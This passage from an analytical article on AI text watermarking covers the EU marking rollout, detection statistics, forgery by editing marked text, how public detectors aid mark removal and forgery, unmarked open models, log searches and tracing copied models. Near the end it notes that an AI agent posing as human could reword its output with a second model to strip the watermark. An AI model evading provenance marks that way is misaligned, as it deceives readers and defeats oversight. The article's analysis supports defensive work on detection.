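| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API text anywhere if the customer turns marking on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
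| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products | No public checker for pasted text |

Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. OpenAI chose a regional rollout, which Rijo reports began in October, so an essay a student in Toronto gets from ChatGPT has no watermark by default. The entry on Google's checker relies on Vappingo, an editing company, which found that the public tool accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text.

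Anthropic warns that Claude's watermark may also be unreliable for six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if someone changes the temperature or the settings that limit how many candidate words the model can choose from. A developer can change these settings quickly, without editing the text.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories of the part of the Code that deals with marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duty if they offer their systems in the EU. Companies that have signed may not be marking their text yet.

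### What a flag proves

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, 300 of which came from a watermarked model, and students paraphrased half of these. The detector flags 90% of the unaltered AI essays, 20% of the paraphrased ones, and 1% of the human-written ones.

| Essays | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 by AI, unedited | 135 | 15 |
| 150 by AI, paraphrased | 30 | 120 |
| 700 by students | 7 | 693 |
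| Total | 172 | 828 |

AI wrote 165 of the 172 flagged essays (96%) and 135 of the 828 unflagged ones (16%). The detector flags 55% of AI essays and 1% of human essays, so a flag makes the odds that AI wrote an essay 55 times as high. The absence of a flag cuts the odds by only slightly more than half, lowering the probability that AI wrote the essay from 30% to 16%.

These figures depend on how common AI essays are. If AI had written only 30 of the 1,000, the same detector would flag about 26 essays, and students would have written 10 of those, or more than a third.

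A university also has to check for several companies' watermarks, and each extra test adds false alarms, as in STEAM's search through many languages. One detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 7 of the 700 students, and five independent ones would flag about 34 unless the university set a stricter threshold for each. The Code's plan for interoperable detectors makes these stricter thresholds necessary unless a public signal in the text shows which detector to use.

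Even a correct flag does not prove that the student cheated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that human writing may test as marked after Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated it. Proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a clear signal, but a translation by Claude carries the full mark. The detector therefore cannot distinguish a student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it from one who asked Claude to write it. It also cannot identify the user, because Claude's mark carries no information about who made the request.

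OpenAI draws no firm conclusion when its public image checker finds no mark. Text calls for even more caution, because rewording often removes the mark without visibly damaging the text.

### Forged marks

A forged watermark makes the detector attribute text to a model that did not write it. Someone could forge one to blame a company for a defamatory statement or to get an honest student accused of using AI.

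The easiest method of forgery is to edit a genuine watermarked text. Suppose Claude writes a 300-word profile of a politician that includes the phrase "was cleared of fraud". A forger changes "cleared" to "convicted" and publishes the profile otherwise unchanged. The edit affects only a few of the positions the detector scores, so the watermark survives and the false statement appears to be Claude's.

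Robustness makes this kind of forgery easier. If a watermark survives the replacement of a fifth of the words, the forger can change 60 words in the profile. Watermarks based on sentence meaning may not prevent this either, because replacing one name or adding "not" can reverse a claim while barely changing the sentence's embedding.

A forger with a large collection of marked text can work out which words the watermark favours, and then add the mark to any text. Working out the words is easiest when the list is fixed. Forging the mark this way takes much more work than changing one word.

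Digital signatures prevent forgery when the text has to stay exactly the same. The company signs the text with a private key, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid one. However, changing a single comma makes the signature invalid.

Fairoze and colleagues have tried to hide such signatures in the choice of words. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, their methods either work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives or become impractical to construct when the text leaves little choice of wording. The first problem is severe for short texts. A typical signature has a few hundred bits, so at about one bit of choice per word it takes up several hundred words. A paraphraser rarely leaves that many words in a row unchanged. As of October 2026, no cryptographic scheme was robust, fast and publicly verifiable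 at once.

Better cryptography cannot remove the conflict altogether, because a robust watermark has to accept texts that differ somewhat from what the model wrote. Even an unforgeable one can guarantee only that a text is within a certain number of edits of the model's output, and one edit was enough to change the politician's acquittal to a conviction.

### The risk of a public detector

Companies could let everyone test text, but a public detector would also help people who want to remove or forge marks. Researchers at Meta measured how much it would help in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*. They tried to remove marks from 1,000 answers of about 360 tokens each, and to add marks to 1,000 human answers of about 220 tokens. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.1%. With Aaronson's rule and a single key, the attacks succeeded this often:

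| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector that shows every token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by paraphrasing | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Remove it by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Forge a mark by rewriting | 0% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Forge one by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |

Revealing token scores is dangerous because they show an attacker which words to change. An exact probability for the whole text is nearly as useful, since the attacker can change one word and see how much the probability changes. A yes-or-no answer mainly tells someone removing a watermark when to stop. It gives a forger little help, although one could keep submitting new versions until the detector flagged one by chance. At a 1% false-positive rate this would take about 100 versions on average, so the company would have to limit the number of tests.

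This weakens the argument that a yes-or-no detector must stay secret to prevent forgery. According to Rijo, OpenAI gave a different reason for secrecy, which was the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Missed watermarks would matter for essays, for example. If anyone could check an essay on a website, many people would take a finding of no watermark as proof that a human wrote it.

Meta's researchers also propose a compromise that uses two keys. The software picks one of them at random for each token. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. In untampered text, both keys should give similar scores. Using the public detector to forge a mark will raise the public key's score much more than the secret key's, and using it to remove a mark will lower the public key's score more.

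The company can test whether the difference between the two scores is larger than chance would explain. It takes the difference at each token, randomly reverses the signs many times and checks how often the total is as extreme as the original total. The strongest forgery method worked on almost all the human texts, but this test caught most of the forgeries.

Splitting the mark between two keys weakens the public detector. If each key marks half the tokens, the surplus detectable with either key is about half as large, so a test with one key needs roughly four times as much text. The balance test is also unlikely to catch the forger who changed "cleared" to "convicted", because the forger made that edit without looking at either score, so it is as likely to disturb one as the other.

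### Models without a mark

People who download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, also run the software that samples its tokens, so they can leave the watermark out. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that people will also be able to use services from companies outside the EU's jurisdiction that don't watermark their text.

One possible solution is to put the mark into the model's parameters. Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed the first such scheme in 2024. Their scheme changes the parameters slightly, so the model writes marked text whatever software runs it, and the key holder can detect the mark from the text alone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove the mark. *OpenStamp* (2026) also proposes a watermark for open models. But a developer has to choose to include such a mark, and no future scheme can add one to the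 unmarked copies people already have.

Unmarked models limit what a detector can find, even if the watermark it looks for is perfect. Suppose half of the 300 AI essays in the example came from an unmarked model. The detector would find about 83 of the other 150 and flag a handful of the rest by chance. The share of unflagged essays written by AI would then rise from 16% to about 24%.

### Paraphrasers that add their own mark

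Text paraphrased by an AI model can still carry a watermark. If a student asks Claude to reword an essay from ChatGPT, Claude chooses the new words, so the essay carries Claude's watermark. The university can no longer show that ChatGPT wrote the original, but it can still detect that AI was involved.

This could help more than making each company's mark more robust. In the original example, suppose students used marked models for 120 of the 150 paraphrases, and the university could detect those as easily as unedited AI text. It would find 90% of the 120 and 20% of the other 30, or 114 paraphrased essays instead of 30. If the total false alarm rate stayed at 1%, the share of unflagged essays written by AI would fall from 16% to about 7%.

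The benefit depends on whether people choose paraphrasers that add a watermark. A student who wants to avoid detection can run a small open model at home, and apps that disguise AI writing have a reason not to add one. The law may not require some paraphrasers to add one either, because Article 50(2) exempts systems that do not substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. A good paraphraser or translator preserves meaning, so whether it is exempt depends on how regulators and courts interpret that exception.

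If paraphrasing and translation tools watermarked their output, detectors would also flag more people who wrote the original text themselves. That result is correct for a regulator who wants to know whether AI processed a text, but it could seriously mislead a teacher who wants to know whose ideas are in it.

### Searching the company's logs

Instead of watermarking its model's text, a company could keep a copy of everything the model writes. To check a suspect text, it would search the copies for one with a similar meaning. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against their own paraphraser, DIPPER. With 15 million stored texts, their search detected 80–97% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

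The method does not affect quality, because the model writes exactly as it would otherwise. It also does not depend on the model having a choice of wording, so it can recognise a long program or a factual answer that would carry little of a watermark. But short answers to common questions resemble one another, whoever writes them, and a person's correct translation may match the model's.

Coincidental matches also become more common as the logs grow. Suppose a human text has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any particular stored answer. The false-positive rate would be 1% with ten million independent answers and 63% with a billion. To lower that rate, the company would have to require a closer match, which would make paraphrased text harder to find.

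The main drawback of keeping logs is the risk to privacy. The logs could contain medical questions, legal advice and unpublished work. Even a search that returns only "yes" or "no" could help someone learn whether a confidential document had passed through the model. The Code therefore requires companies that keep logs to limit them to output, restrict access and delete entries once they have served their purpose. Users must also have control over what the company logs. That control is a sensible protection, but it may let a student who plans to cheat turn logging off.

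Logs can be forged in a different way. Someone could paste a classmate's essay into a chatbot and ask it to repeat the text word for word. A later search would find the essay in the logs, making it look as if AI had written it. A watermark would be much less misleading here, because watermarking works by influencing the model's choice of words, and a model that copies a text has almost no choice.

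The two methods can therefore correct each other's errors. If someone forges a quotation by editing Claude's profile of the politician, the edited text will still carry the watermark, but a stored copy of the original would show that Claude wrote "cleared". Because storing text reduces privacy, short-term logs for investigating serious disputes seem easier to justify than a permanent archive for checking homework.

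### Labels for readers

Article 50(4) requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A watermark could help check whether publishers follow this rule, but detecting one would not show whether someone had reviewed the text.

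Social media platforms can look for the mark more effectively than readers can, because they can combine many posts from one account. Suppose an account has 50 posts of 60 tokens each. Even if paraphrase has reduced the surplus of green words to 4.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the 3,000 tokens together give a z-score of about 4.9, compared with about 0.7 for a single post. This works only if most of the account's text came from the same marked model. The Code does not require marks on texts this short, though Anthropic intends to mark all text from its supported models.

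The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks but does not consider them responsible for other people's AI content. A platform that adds labels can reasonably write "contains a Claude watermark" on a post that tests positive. It should not call other posts human-written, though readers may assume they are if only some of the AI text is labeled.

### Filtering training data

AI companies may want to keep machine-written text out of the material they use to train new models. Watermarks suit this well, because most people who publish AI text have no reason to hide it from a training filter, and mistakes do little harm. A false alarm removes one document from the training data but doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

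A filter can be useful without finding every marked document. Suppose marked AI text makes up 20% of a collection. A filter that removes 60% of it, along with 1% of the human text, lowers the AI share to about 9%.

In practice, a company can easily filter out its own model's text, but it needs access to its competitors' detectors to find text from their models, and it would have to run those detectors on billions of documents. Simple word-level marks take little compute to check at that scale, but sentence-level schemes that generate new candidates during detection would be far too slow.

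### Tracing copied models

A developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers without permission. If those answers are watermarked, the new model may learn some of the watermark's word preferences. The title of *Watermarking makes language models radioactive*, a paper by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues cited in *TextSeal2* (2026), refers to this effect.

A faint trace can be enough, because the investigator can generate as much text as necessary from the suspected copy. If 51% of its words are green instead of 50%, about 40,000 tokens give a z-score of 4. An excess of only 0.1 percentage points requires four million tokens, which is still feasible for a large company. The investigator should also test models known not to have trained on marked text, in case the key happens to mark phrases that all models use as green.

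Using a watermark to trace copies conflicts with the strongest guarantee of quality, undetectability as Christ, Gunn and Zamir define it, which requires that no efficient test can find the watermark without the key. A second model that learned to predict the marked choices would provide such a test. A company that wants to trace copies therefore needs a mark with patterns that another model can learn, and those patterns can also help an attacker forge the mark.

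A trace does not prove deliberate copying either, because a model trained on ordinary web pages will also pick up some marked text, and will pick up more as more companies add watermarks. A strong trace supports an investigation, but the company would need other evidence, such as records of unusually heavy use of its model, to show how the text got into the training data.

### Catching deliberate deception

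Text watermarks are least useful against people trying to deceive. Someone running a disinformation campaign can use a model that doesn't watermark its output, either to write the text or to reword watermarked text. A detector will still catch people who are careless or unaware of the watermark, and that may be worthwhile when a company has to review millions of texts. But the detection rates in published tests do not apply to an opponent who can choose the most effective way to evade detection.

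An AI agent cannot leave out its watermark, because separate software adds it as the agent writes. The watermark could therefore help identify text that an agent posts while pretending to be human. However, an agent that can run a second model can use it to reword the text and try to remove the watermark, just as a person can.

An investigator may learn nothing from a missing watermark, because the detector flags text from a model that doesn't watermark its output no more often than it flags human writing.
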